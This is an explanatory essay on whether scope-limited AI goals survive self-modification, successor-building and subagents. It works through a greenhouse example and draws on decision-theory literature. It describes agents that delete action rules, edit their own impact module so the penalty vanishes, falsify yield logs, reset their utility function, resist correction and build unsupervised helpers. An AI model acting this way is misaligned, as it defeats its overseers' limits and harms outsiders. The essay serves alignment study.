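# Whether scope-limited AI goals survive self-modification and delegation to subagents

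## What is a scope-limited goal, and when is it reflectively stable?

A scope-limited goal is one that an AI agent pursues only within a bounded domain, such as one building, one week or one task. The domain is the set of outcomes, places, times or variables that the goal is about. AI safety researchers have proposed such goals as a way to get useful work from a very capable system without giving it a reason to reshape the rest of the world. The proposal depends on the limit lasting. A capable agent may be able to rewrite its own code, design its successor or set other agents to work, each of which gives it a chance to drop the limit or get around it.

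The usual model of such an agent comes from decision theory. A utility function U assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. Since the agent rarely knows exactly what an action will lead to, it compares actions by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the action makes each one:

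EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

Here a is an action and w is a possible history of the world. A plan with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 1.0 and a 50% chance of one worth 0.6 has an expected utility of 0.80. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility is a maximiser. When theorists write that an agent "prefers" or "approves" something, they mean only that its decision procedure ranks that option higher or permits it.

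### A greenhouse agent

Suppose an AI agent runs one greenhouse for one season. Its score depends on the yield, from 0 for no crop to 1 for the best crop the greenhouse could produce. The agent can work alone or build a helper, and the invented numbers below show what it expects from each choice.

| What the agent does | Expected score in the greenhouse | Harm outside the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
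| Works alone | 0.80 | none |
| Builds a helper that works only on the same greenhouse | 0.90 | none |
| Builds a helper that may act anywhere | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The helper that may act anywhere gets its extra 0.05 by diverting the neighbours' water. The neighbours lose 0.30, measured on the same scale as the yield.

This agent's domain is limited in space (one greenhouse), time (one season) and subject (the yield). An agent with the open-ended goal of growing as many tomatoes as possible would gain from every field, river and future year it controlled. The greenhouse agent does not value any of those for their own sake, so it has less reason to seek power over them. *Limited AGI*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that a system with limited tasks may need only limited resources and cognitive ability. Its designers can then avoid running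 a dangerous search for plans, which is easier than ensuring that the search produces a harmless plan.

A limited scope gives an agent less reason to acquire outside resources, but some reason remains. The neighbours' water adds nothing to the agent's score directly, but it raises the yield, which counts for a great deal. Yudkowsky lists this as an obstacle because more resources and better thinking help with almost any task, so designers would have to counteract the pull towards them in many separate places. A goal limited in space and time may also place no limit on effort. An agent that is never quite certain the crop is safe can always raise the probability slightly by adding another sensor or reserve tank.

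### Where the limit can sit

Designers can put the scope limit in four places, and the resulting agents may behave alike until one has the chance to build another agent.

A limit on what an agent values is part of its utility function. Two histories of the world that match inside the domain get the same utility, however much they differ elsewhere. The greenhouse agent as described so far has only this limit. It is indifferent to the neighbours but would not necessarily leave them alone. Given the scores in the table, it would choose the helper that takes their water.

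A limit on actions restricts what an agent may do without changing its values. For example, the agent might be allowed to operate only the vents, lamps and pumps of its own greenhouse. It then looks for the best plan among those permitted. Because the rule covers the agent's own actions, its designers must decide separately whether the agent may build a helper and whether the helper's actions count as the agent's.

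With a limit by penalty, the agent may act anywhere, but its score is the yield minus λ times its effect outside the domain, where λ is a weight that the designers choose. At λ = 1, the helper that may act anywhere is worth 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, less than working alone. At λ = 0.1, it is worth 0.92, more than the helper that keeps to the greenhouse. The two helpers are worth the same at λ = 1/6, so a smaller λ does not change the agent's choice in this case. A penalty also needs a formula for measuring the outside effect, called an impact measure, which must include effects that the agent causes through a helper.

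An agent with a limit on its reasoning leaves certain consequences, or certain routes of influence, out of its planning. If its model of the world stops at the greenhouse wall, it never considers diverting the water, because the model doesn't include the neighbours' pipe. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, describes roughly this kind of agent under the name "scoped consequentialism". It has a goal and a scope, and the scope restricts both what it does and what it thinks about while deciding. Critch takes the idea from the scope of work in an ordinary contract. An electrician may change things in a customer's home through the agreed repairs, but may not slip in to unplug the living-room heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault. Rigging the thermostat to send e-mails from the customer's account would also be well outside the job, even though it involves touching only electrical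 equipment.

Critch thinks it is a mistake to combine the goal and the scope in a single objective function, as a penalty does, though he does not argue the point in full. His wider view is that boundaries between systems are more basic than preferences, because an observer can measure the flow of information across a boundary but can only infer preferences from behaviour. Limits on reasoning are hard to impose in practice because general intelligence does not come in separable parts. Yudkowsky observes that a general system has no separate hand-made modules for thinking about cars and planes, so a designer cannot just make one of them weaker. An agent that understands pumps and pipes well enough to run a greenhouse probably understands them outside it too.

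Designers can write any of these limits into a program, as a utility formula, a filter on commands, a penalty term or a truncated model of the world. Training can also produce them. An agent whose reward depends only on one greenhouse may come to value only that greenhouse, and an agent that training corrects whenever it touches outside equipment may acquire a rule against doing so. Learned limits are harder to identify. Critch describes machine learning as three nested loops: people decide what to reward, training adjusts the system to earn that reward, and the trained system then runs. Each inner loop can depart from the intentions behind the loop around it. An agent that never left the greenhouse in training might care about nothing else, might be following a rule, or might never have come across a useful plan that led outside. Its training record would look the same in all three cases,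 but the helper it chose might differ between them.

### Rewriting, replacing and delegating

An agent self-modifies when it changes its own code, its goals or its way of deciding. A successor is an agent that it builds to take its place. A subagent is an agent, or an agent-like process, that it creates or directs to serve its goal. Theorists usually treat these as one kind of choice because in each case the agent forecasts what a program would do later and judges the forecast by its present standards. They say that a property "tiles" if it passes intact from each agent to the next, like a repeating pattern on a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

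Self-modification, building a successor and building a subagent differ in what remains afterwards. Self-modification replaces the agent's old way of deciding, and a successor takes over from an agent that then stops. When an agent builds a subagent, the original keeps running with its own limit intact, but the subagent may lack that limit, which would make it an unscoped subagent. For example, an agent with a rule on its own actions would break the rule by working the neighbours' valves, but it may be able to obey the rule literally and still build a subagent that works them. This arrangement is also safer in one respect, because the original can supervise the subagent and switch it off. Yudkowsky suggests that agents in general would want to build limits into a subagent whose goals did not quite match their own.

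A subagent can be a part of the AI itself as well as a separate machine. In Yudkowsky's strict version of a bounded task, the AI tries to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation. The greenhouse agent would fail that test, even with a modest overall goal, if its forecasting routine sought the best possible weather forecast with no limit on the computers it used.

### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

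A property is reflectively consistent if agents that have it would approve a successor that also has it, and reflectively stable if they would approve only successors that also have it. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent whose utility function counts only paperclips. A successor with some other aim would make fewer paperclips, so the agent builds only other paperclip maximisers, and its goal is stable. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions purely by what they cause, is a common example of a property that is not even reflectively consistent. Other agents may predict how a causal decision theorist decides and treat it accordingly, so it can do better by changing itself to decide differently.

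Yudkowsky defines stability "in some regard", so an agent can be stable in one respect but not in another. The greenhouse agent might approve only successors that value the same yield, yet approve one that has no rule about staying inside. Its values would then be stable even though its conduct was not. We therefore can't say whether a scope limit is stable until we specify whether it is part of the agent's values or a rule about its conduct.

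A stable goal can also be a bad one, as the paperclip example shows. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title phrase for a property that could be set in several ways, each of which an agent would keep once it had it. He contrasts this with ordinary defects, such as playing poker badly or crashing on seeing a picture of a dolphin, which a self-improving system will probably repair as it becomes more capable. A system with the wrong goal has no fault by its own standards. The same is true of a badly drawn domain. If the designers carelessly define "the greenhouse" to include a stretch of the shared water main, a more capable agent will understand that definition better but have no reason to correct it.

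Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, accepted the concept in a comment on Yudkowsky's page but favoured a different approach to design. He would build a system that defers to human judgement and adopts the settings people would endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the right setting in advance. People could then correct a scope limit later, but the system's willingness to defer would also have to survive self-modification and delegation.

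### A satisficer that approves a maximiser

Satisficing is the standard example of a property that is consistent but not stable. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, without looking for the best one. This seems a natural design for a limited agent, because the agent can stop when the result is good enough.

Suppose the greenhouse agent is a satisficer with a threshold of 0.85. Working alone, it expects to score only 0.80, so it considers two redesigns of itself, an improved satisficer with an expected score of 0.90 and a maximiser with an expected score of 0.95. Both scores are above the threshold, so the agent approves both redesigns. Satisficing is reflectively consistent because the agent approves the improved satisficer, but it is not reflectively stable because the agent also approves the maximiser. The agent checks only whether a plan's expected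 score is high enough, so it doesn't reject a plan for creating a successor that maximises.

A satisficer's rule permits it to become a maximiser but doesn't require it to. Both redesigns pass, so something outside the rule has to break the tie. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that the maximiser will often be the easier route. A maximiser of a given utility function does at least as well on that function as a satisficer, because it never passes over the better decision. If working out a good strategy is hard and rewriting itself is simple, a satisficer can reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser, which then works out the strategy. Readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no incentive to change. Armstrong answered that it has no incentive to stay as it is, either. His argument establishes that a satisficer has an easy way to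 stop satisficing, but how often it would do so depends on the tie-breaker.

Sometimes there is no tie, because only a maximiser meets the threshold. A reader of Armstrong's essay gave the example of Sally, a game-show contestant who needs an expected 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to a second round, where the host offers her 9 and, if she declines, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too few. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she can meet her threshold only by rewriting herself as one. Another reader replied that an agent that chose a whole strategy in advance, instead of one move at a time, would not need to rewrite itself. That is correct, but in Sally's game such an agent plays exactly as the maximiser does.

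A satisficer barred from changing its own code could still build a separate maximiser, and one reader pointed out that this helper might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had what it needed. Armstrong also rejected the fix of requiring that expected utility, once above the threshold, never fall below it again, because the agent could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off so that it never learned anything that would lower its estimate.

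The most searching objection concerned where the threshold sits. Armstrong's model puts it outside the utility function, as a rule about when to stop, but it could go inside. Suppose the greenhouse agent's utility rises with the yield up to 0.85 and is flat from there on, and the two redesigns deliver 0.90 and 0.95 for certain. Both are then worth 0.85 to the agent, so it is indifferent. If its utility is instead 1 for a yield between 0.85 and 0.92 and 0 for any other yield, it rejects the successor that maximises yield. Armstrong replied that such an agent is simply a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the disagreement was about words. He had already noted that it might use its spare effort to count its paperclips obsessively in case it had miscounted. On the objector's view, any agent with a restriction outside its utility function, satisficer or not, is like a man who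 wants only money and can exempt himself from the law whenever he likes.

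## Would an agent rewrite a goal that counts only outcomes in its domain?

A limit on what an agent values ought to last. A man who wants only money may exempt himself from the law because it gets in his way, but he has no similar reason to stop wanting money. The argument goes back to Steve Omohundro, who held in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system will protect its utility function from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

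### Judging a new goal by the present one

According to Omohundro (2009) in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a conference talk on the paper, a change to an agent's own software affects everything the agent does afterwards. The lasting benefit of a faster algorithm gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself, but a rewrite that subtly alters its goal does lasting damage. To decide, the agent forecasts what the rewritten version would do and scores that forecast with its current utility function. A future self with a different goal will usually serve the current goal worse, so the agent rejects the change. Omohundro gives the example of a malicious arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against its original goal for the rest of its existence. Because later versions will also rewrite themselves, the agent also benefits from stating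 its goal explicitly, which makes them less likely to alter it by mistake.

The same reasoning applies when somebody tries to widen a goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its utility function because it would then play less chess. The greenhouse agent would reject a change that made it also care about the field next door if watering that field left less water for the tomatoes.

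Omohundro allows three exceptions. First, an agent's utility function might refer to its own stored copy, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment the stored function reads zero. That agent does best by changing the copy. Second, an agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. The third exception, which he finds the most interesting and credits to Carl Shulman, is a threat. An agent can deter others from harming it by adding to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge leaves the agent worse off, and letting them see the change. The 2013 text adds that a very poor system might accept payment to make promoting a marketer's products one of its goals, and that a defeated system would accept a partial change of goals to avoid destruction. In the cases of threat, payment and defeat, the agent changes its goal because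 others will then treat it better.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to examine the claim, assigning an agent's desires at random instead of assuming particular ones. He still found that the agent would be biased towards keeping its desires, though not certain to keep them.

### Three ways to score a rewrite

Whether the argument works depends on how the agent scores its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves theorems about this dependence. In its model, an agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and the policy that will choose its next action. A policy is a rule that maps everything that has happened so far to an action. In a variant, the agent picks its next utility function instead of its next policy, and its later versions act on that function. The agent can make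 any modification at any time. Modifications earn no utility in themselves, and the environment does not react to them.

Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and utility that arrives one step later counts only γ times as much, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A constant utility of 1 per step is therefore worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the most that any agent can get. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas for the value Q of a choice:

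- Hedonistic: Q = E[u_next + γ × V_next(current policy)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u_now + γ × V_now(current policy)]
- Realistic: Q = E[u_now + γ × V_now(next policy)]

E stands for expected value, and V for the value of everything after the present step. The subscript shows which utility function is used for scoring, and the bracket contains the policy the agent assumes it will follow. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep following its present policy, however it modifies itself. A realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how it will behave after the modification.

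Suppose the greenhouse agent scores the crop every week, γ is 0.9, and the greenhouse runs indefinitely. Tending the crop brings 0.8 a week, which is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The agent discovers that it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it does, it still tends the crop this week, but from next week its new self has no reason to work, and the neglected crop is worth 0.1 a week. By the original goal, the switch is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.7. The three agents value the switch very differently.

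| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching to "always 1" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | switches |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | may do either |
| Realistic | 8 | 1.7 | keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score of 10, because it uses the new function to do the scoring. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to such a function is always optimal for an agent of this kind. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it enter a command resetting its utility function to a constant 1. After that it only needs to make sure nobody changes the function back, and in the worst case it cares only about its own survival. They warn that designs based on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect reward, tend to have this fault when they optimise the utility of each moment as it comes.

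The ignorant agent goes wrong by accident. It values the switch at 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8 because it assumes it will keep tending the crop under its old policy forever. A second theorem shows that such an agent values all modifications equally, so it has no reason to avoid those that damage it. An agent is typically ignorant in this sense if its designers gave it a world model in which its actions can never affect the agent itself.

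The theorem shows that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Suppose an optimal policy picked a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so this choice would have a lower expected value than keeping the old policy, and an optimal policy would not have made it. The successor must therefore be optimal too, and by induction so must every later policy. The guarantee covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so a later policy could contain terrible instructions for situations that should never arise.

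Everitt and colleagues conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. Designers of such an agent do not have to punish self-modification, which is an advantage because some modifications are useful, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way. A ban might not work anyway. Omohundro expected that an agent averse to altering itself would build "proxy agents" to run the altered computations instead.

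### What this protects in a domain goal

"Harmless" in the theorem means harmless by the original utility function. For a goal limited to one greenhouse, only what happens to the greenhouse counts. Suppose a realistic greenhouse agent considers adding the field next door to its goal. It scores each version of the goal by the greenhouse alone, and as before, the first week brings 0.8 in every case.

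| Rewritten goal | Weekly greenhouse score afterwards | Value to the present agent |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 | 8.00 |
| Adds the field, which shares the greenhouse's water | 0.60 | 6.20 |
| Adds the field, using only spare capacity | 0.80 | 8.00 |
| Adds the field, and the neighbour pays for this in water | 0.85 | 8.45 |

The agent rejects the version that shares the water, just as the chess robot rejects checkers. It is indifferent to the version that uses only spare capacity. That successor might flood the field, buy it or drive its owner off it, and the present agent would not object as long as the tomatoes did equally well. Bill Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues improved on this with a theorem that covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. But the tie-break decides whether the greenhouse agent acquires a concern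 for the field, and either outcome counts as safe under the theorem.

In the previous section's terms, the part of the goal that covers its domain is reflectively stable, but the absence of any goal outside that domain is only reflectively consistent.

The neighbour's offer of water gives the agent a positive reason to widen its goal. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the environment does not respond to modifications. The offer resembles Omohundro's example of a marketer who pays a poor system to promote his products. Without an outside response of this kind, a wider goal can never produce a higher yield than the narrow one for a perfect maximiser, because the original agent already does whatever most improves the yield.

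Exact ties are probably rare. Managing a field uses some electricity and computing time that the greenhouse might need, and it may provoke the neighbours, so a narrow successor will often be slightly better for the tomatoes. A successor with goals outside the greenhouse could also be slightly better, because it might come across a useful pump. In either case, the agent decides based on small side effects on the tomatoes and gives no weight to the harm to the neighbours.

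A time limit also produces ties. If the goal covers one season, nothing that happens after the last day affects the agent's utility. A successor that shuts down on that day scores the same as one that goes on to take over the district, provided neither harms the harvest. The agent has no reason to prefer the takeover, but its designers cannot rely on its goal to bring about the shutdown.

Goal preservation is also a problem when designers have drawn the domain badly. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct a mistaken utility function. Having the agent learn its domain from people doesn't avoid this if its utility function is supposed to change as it learns. A realistic agent will judge the change by the function it started with and rewrite itself into an agent that no longer learns. It may also remove any built-in tendency to explore, since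 exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

The theorem also does not cover tampering with the evidence. A realistic chess agent won't reset its utility function, but it might still alter the chessboard program to report wins. Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal by what should happen in the world, because a chess robot whose goal is to maximize its internal count of victories can just increase the count. A greenhouse agent with a goal about the figure in its yield log could likewise change the figure without acting outside its domain.

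### Is abandoning a goal irrational?

Omohundro argued that we should expect rational agents in general to preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan and colleagues call this means-rationality and distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because before the change it has not yet failed, and after the change it no longer has the goal. They accept that keeping a goal normally makes success more likely. They claim only that means-rationality permits an agent to give up a goal, and don't predict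 that agents will.

Online discussion of the paper focused on the moment when the agent decides whether to keep its goal. In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. One critic replied that on Monday she could already foresee one failure if she dropped the goal and none if she kept it, so by her current goal she should keep it. Southan answered that there would be no failures either way, because she no longer has the goal on Tuesday, so declining cake then is a failure by "the goal" but not by "her goal".

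Another critic gave the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue then and pressing the button is necessary to get it painted. The paper anticipates this objection and replies that an agent can rationally set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic answered that neglecting the necessary means is irrational whether or not the agent still has the goal when the results arrive.

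The two sides moved closer together in the rest of the exchange. Several readers suspected that the argument fits only short-sighted agents, or the hedonistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, which do not judge the future by their present goal. Southan rejected both readings. He defined a terminal goal as anything an agent pursues for its own sake, and thought an agent could have such a goal without caring about it the way a committed pacifist cares about avoiding murder. A critic then proposed that developers will probably build systems that add up future results, each judged by the system's present values, partly because humans are roughly like that and useful alternatives are hard to specify. Southan found this plausible, but replied that it is a claim about which systems people will build and does not follow from instrumental rationality alone.

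Marian's critic seems right about any agent that plans by expected utility, because such an agent gives not pressing the button a low score when it decides. Southan and colleagues are right that an agent could have a goal without planning that way. This is consistent with the theorems, in which three agents start with the same utility function and only the realistic one is sure to keep it. Designers who rely on a domain goal to last therefore need evidence of how their system plans, specifically that it plans realistically, as well as evidence of what its goal is.

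### Agents that make small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model but relaxed that assumption. They focused mainly on the ε-optimiser, an agent whose choices are worth at most a small amount ε less than the best available. They also studied perfect optimisers with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. For each kind, they worked out the most value the agent could lose from step t onwards.

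| Agent | Its imperfection | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser | Chooses up to ε below the best | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) |
| Misaligned | Utility function off by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) |
| Ignorant | Probabilities of observations off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) |
| Impatient | Uses γ where a larger γ* is correct | about (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), with k = −1/log₂ γ |

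"Ignorant" here means having inaccurate beliefs about the world and is unrelated to Everitt's ignorant agent. Only the ε-optimiser's bound grows with time. The other losses can be large. For example, an agent that discounts by 0.9 when 0.99 is correct may lose about 87 of a possible 100. But the ability to rewrite itself doesn't increase these losses, because a perfect optimiser never makes a change that looks worse by its own view, even if that view is mistaken. A greenhouse agent whose utility function gives the field a small weight by mistake would keep the mistake without adding to it.

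The ε-optimiser's bound follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ when the agent looks ahead from step 1. This must be at most ε, the agent's tolerance, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the most any agent can get is 10, and the possible loss is 0.1 at first, about 1 by week 23, and the full 10 from week 45 onwards. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to the bound with a chain of policies, each of which sets the next. In the greenhouse, the agent would tend the crop perfectly under the first 44 policies and let it die under all later ones. Seen from week 1, that loss is about 0.097, which is within the tolerance.

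A rare event can have the same effect. Suppose a signal has a 1% chance of appearing in the first week, and the agent adopts a successor that will neglect the crop forever if the signal appears. The expected loss is only about 0.09, but the agent loses 9 if the signal does appear.

If ε is zero, the harmlessness theorem holds again, but with probability 1 instead of in every case. The contrast with agents that cannot self-modify assumes that such an agent stays within ε of the best in every situation it meets. A fixed policy that was good for 44 weeks and terrible afterwards would do just as badly without any rewriting. Self-modification adds danger when it replaces a decision procedure that reliably makes only small errors with one that has no such guarantee. The bounds are also worst cases, for agents that can rewrite themselves without limit and have no humans to correct them. Tětek and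 colleagues do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate, and they allow that any deterioration might be much slower.

With a domain goal, the tolerance widens the range of successors an agent could accept. A perfect maximiser would reject a successor whose outside interests caused a loss of 0.05 in the greenhouse, but an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 could accept it. A time limit on the goal may help. If the goal covers a single season and the agent does not discount within it, γ is 1 and the growth factor disappears, so the expected loss from any later week onwards is at most ε. Tětek and colleagues left the finite, undiscounted case to future work, but the first step of their proof carries over to it.

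## Which kinds of limit would a self-modifying agent remove?

A scope limit inside the utility function has some protection, because the agent judges every rewrite by that function. Limits elsewhere in the agent's design, such as a rule on actions, have less. Suppose the greenhouse agent values only the yield but may operate only its own vents, lamps and pumps, and its best permitted plan scores 0.80. If it could also open the neighbours' valves, its best plan would score 0.88. Deleting the rule keeps every permitted plan available and adds new ones, so it cannot make the agent's best plan worse unless other people react to the deletion. If the agent is permitted to edit its own code, it deletes the rule and gains 0.08. If the rule also forbids self-edits, the agent keeps it, but only because deletion is not among the plans it compares.

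### A penalty that the agent calculates itself

A limit by penalty looks safer because the penalty is part of the score. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the score as

U = u − μR

This is the penalty formula from the greenhouse example, with μ in place of λ, u in place of the yield, and R as the agent's impact on the world. u has an upper bound but R does not, so the agent can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain in u.

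To calculate R, the agent compares the world in which it was switched on with a world in which a fault in a wire kept it off. In one version, designers choose millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching the agent on makes to the probability of any combination of their values. The agent estimates these probabilities with its own prediction module, which Armstrong and Levinstein call P′, so nobody has to measure all the variables precisely.

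They warn that R is therefore not a utility function. It does not depend only on how the world turns out, because the agent calculates it with one of its own modules, which a self-modifying agent can change. Suppose μ is 1 and the module correctly estimates that the helper that may act anywhere has an impact of 0.30. The agent could edit the module to give the same probabilities whether the agent is on or off, which would make R zero for every plan.

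| Plan | Yield | Score using the present module | Score using the edited module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the helper that keeps to the greenhouse | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Edit the module, then build the helper that may act anywhere | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

If R means the calculation that the current module performs, the second plan is worth 0.65 and the agent rejects it. Armstrong and Levinstein describe this as a general argument for stability: an agent committed to low impact will make sure its future copies have low impact too. The realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues reason the same way. But if R means whatever number the module returns, the second plan is worth 0.95 and the agent makes the edit.

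The designers therefore need to define P′ mathematically. Defining it as the output of a particular physical module fails because the agent can modify the module. Armstrong and Levinstein do not find the general argument fully reassuring, since it may be unclear which kind of definition a program contains. Some of the estimating may also happen outside P′. For example, if sensor readings pass through a filter before reaching the module, the agent could change the filter to block reports of dry pipes. A penalty that the agent measures afresh at every step has another weakness, because the agent's present and later selves may disagree about what counts as impact.

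Armstrong and Levinstein also make the broader claim, citing Omohundro, that an agent with any goal that is not a utility function will try to change that goal if it can. This is too strong, because a satisficer need not change its goal and an agent with a well-defined penalty has a reason to keep the penalty.

In a footnote they add that a stable utility function combined with an unstable one gives an unstable whole. Omohundro's example of an unstable function rewards the agent for every moment its stored utility function reads zero. Suppose that reward is worth 1 a week and the designers add the crop yield to it. The agent gets 0.8 a week from the crop if it leaves its stored function alone, and 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 if it overwrites the function and neglects the crop. Adding the yield makes overwriting less attractive, but the agent still does it. With a reward of only 0.5 a week, overwriting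 would bring 0.6, and the agent would leave the function alone. The footnote is therefore best read as saying that the combined function is unstable in some situations but not all. A yield term gives a badly defined penalty no protection, because disabling the penalty also frees the agent to raise the yield.

Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that if even one utility function is unstable, then almost all (in the mathematical sense) are unstable, because mixing an unstable function into any stable one produces an unstable function. But they think that nearly all the utility functions people would naturally think of are stable.

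### An agent that counts only today

Some researchers have proposed a limit on reasoning called myopia as a safeguard. A myopic agent cares only about the present step, question or episode. Suppose the greenhouse agent counts only today's yield, measured in crates. A supplier offers it extra heat that would raise today's yield by 2 crates, on the condition that it installs a program that makes it run the supplier's errands tomorrow. Those errands would reduce tomorrow's yield by 5 crates. The agent accepts because it ignores tomorrow's loss, although the greenhouse loses a net 3 crates over the two days.

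If the supplier repeats the offer every day for a week, the agent accepts every time. It gains 2 crates on the first day. On each of the other six days it gains 2 and loses 5, so it ends the week 16 crates worse off than if it had always refused, and it will lose another 5 on the eighth day. From the second day onwards, each day's agent would have been better off if all of them had refused. Each still accepts because refusing can't undo the previous day's deal and it gives no weight to the next day.

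The same agent is indifferent to changes in tomorrow's goal that don't affect today's yield. If someone proposes that from midnight it should care about every field in the district, today's yield is the same whether it agrees or not. It therefore has no reason to build or refuse a far-sighted successor, and a bonus of a hundredth of a crate today would be enough to make it accept the change.

An agent that is only partly short-sighted has a reason to change itself. Suppose it values crates at full weight on the present day and at half weight on every later day. On Wednesday it will have the chance to gain 2 crates by giving up 3 on Thursday. The deal is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by Wednesday's weights, so the agent will accept it on Wednesday. But on Monday it gives both days half weight, so the deal is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The agent would therefore rewrite itself on Monday to refuse the deal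 on Wednesday. This removes the short-sightedness of its later selves, but its own decisions on Monday still favour Monday.

The general test is whether the relative weights of two future days change as those days approach. With a constant discount factor γ, they stay the same, so the agent's earlier and later selves agree. A half-weight agent fails the test because its relative weights change. A fully myopic agent gives future days no weight, so it never wants to bind its later selves.

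A limited model of the world raises a similar question. If the greenhouse agent's model stops at the wall, the agent predicts no benefit from adding the neighbours' pipes to it. But if the water pressure keeps dropping at times the model can't explain, an agent looking for better ways to forecast the yield has a reason to extend its model beyond the wall. If it does, it will discover the water it could divert. A limit on reasoning is therefore more likely to last if it doesn't make the agent worse at its task inside the domain.

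### Do agents drift towards using every route of influence?

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) treats myopia and several other limits as examples of one phenomenon. A full agent would use every way it could influence its score, while a partial agent leaves some of them unused. For example, a good weather forecaster changes the forecast to fit the weather but never tries to change the weather. An agent that leaves its own off switch alone is also partial.

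The game of chicken is another example. Two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A player who considers only the present round takes the other driver's behaviour as given, but one who considers that the other driver knows its strategy could win more often by going straight more often.

Demski had long assumed that partial agents would not last. He saw an "immense pressure toward full agency", partly because an agent that ignores a route of influence can usually do better by using it. For example, an agent that heavily discounts the future can lose its resources bit by bit to a more patient trader. He therefore expected that attempts to make AI safe by engineering partial agency would fail.

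Demski then gives a counterpoint to his own view, based on how systems learn. Suppose designers train a forecasting system on one question at a time. On Monday, the system could give a slightly worse answer that changes events and makes Tuesday's question much easier. Its score would fall by 0.1 on Monday and rise by 0.5 on Tuesday. Training adjusts the parts of the system that produced Monday's answer by Monday's score, so those parts lose 0.1. The parts that answered Tuesday's question gain 0.5, including some that did nothing to make it easier, which Demski compares to parasites. Over many rounds, the parts that don't give the worse answer on Monday grow stronger and can take over, even though the manipulation would have reduced the system's total error.

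Reinforcement learning credits earlier actions with later rewards, so it can support plans that span several days. But it usually discounts distant rewards, and it requires the agent to return to similar situations and try again. Demski tentatively concludes that selection processes such as learning produce partial agents by default, and he knew of no training set-up that rewards full agency.

He calls these ideas very rough intuitions and does not claim that every learning algorithm produces partial agents. He also doubts that partial and full agency can be cleanly distinguished. One exception he discusses is an inner optimiser, a learned component that itself searches for good plans. Training may keep improving it because one coherent structure both makes the sacrifice and receives the gain. It could also give short-sighted answers during training while having longer-term goals.

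Readers of the essay disagreed about how far training would limit such a component. Wei Dai suggested that it might care about the error figure recorded in the computer's memory and take over the machine to overwrite that figure once it was capable enough. Another reader thought this unlikely because training tends to produce simpler goals. A third described how a good goal might change after training, when the system notices that accurate answers always coincide with a certain value in memory and starts to pursue that value instead.

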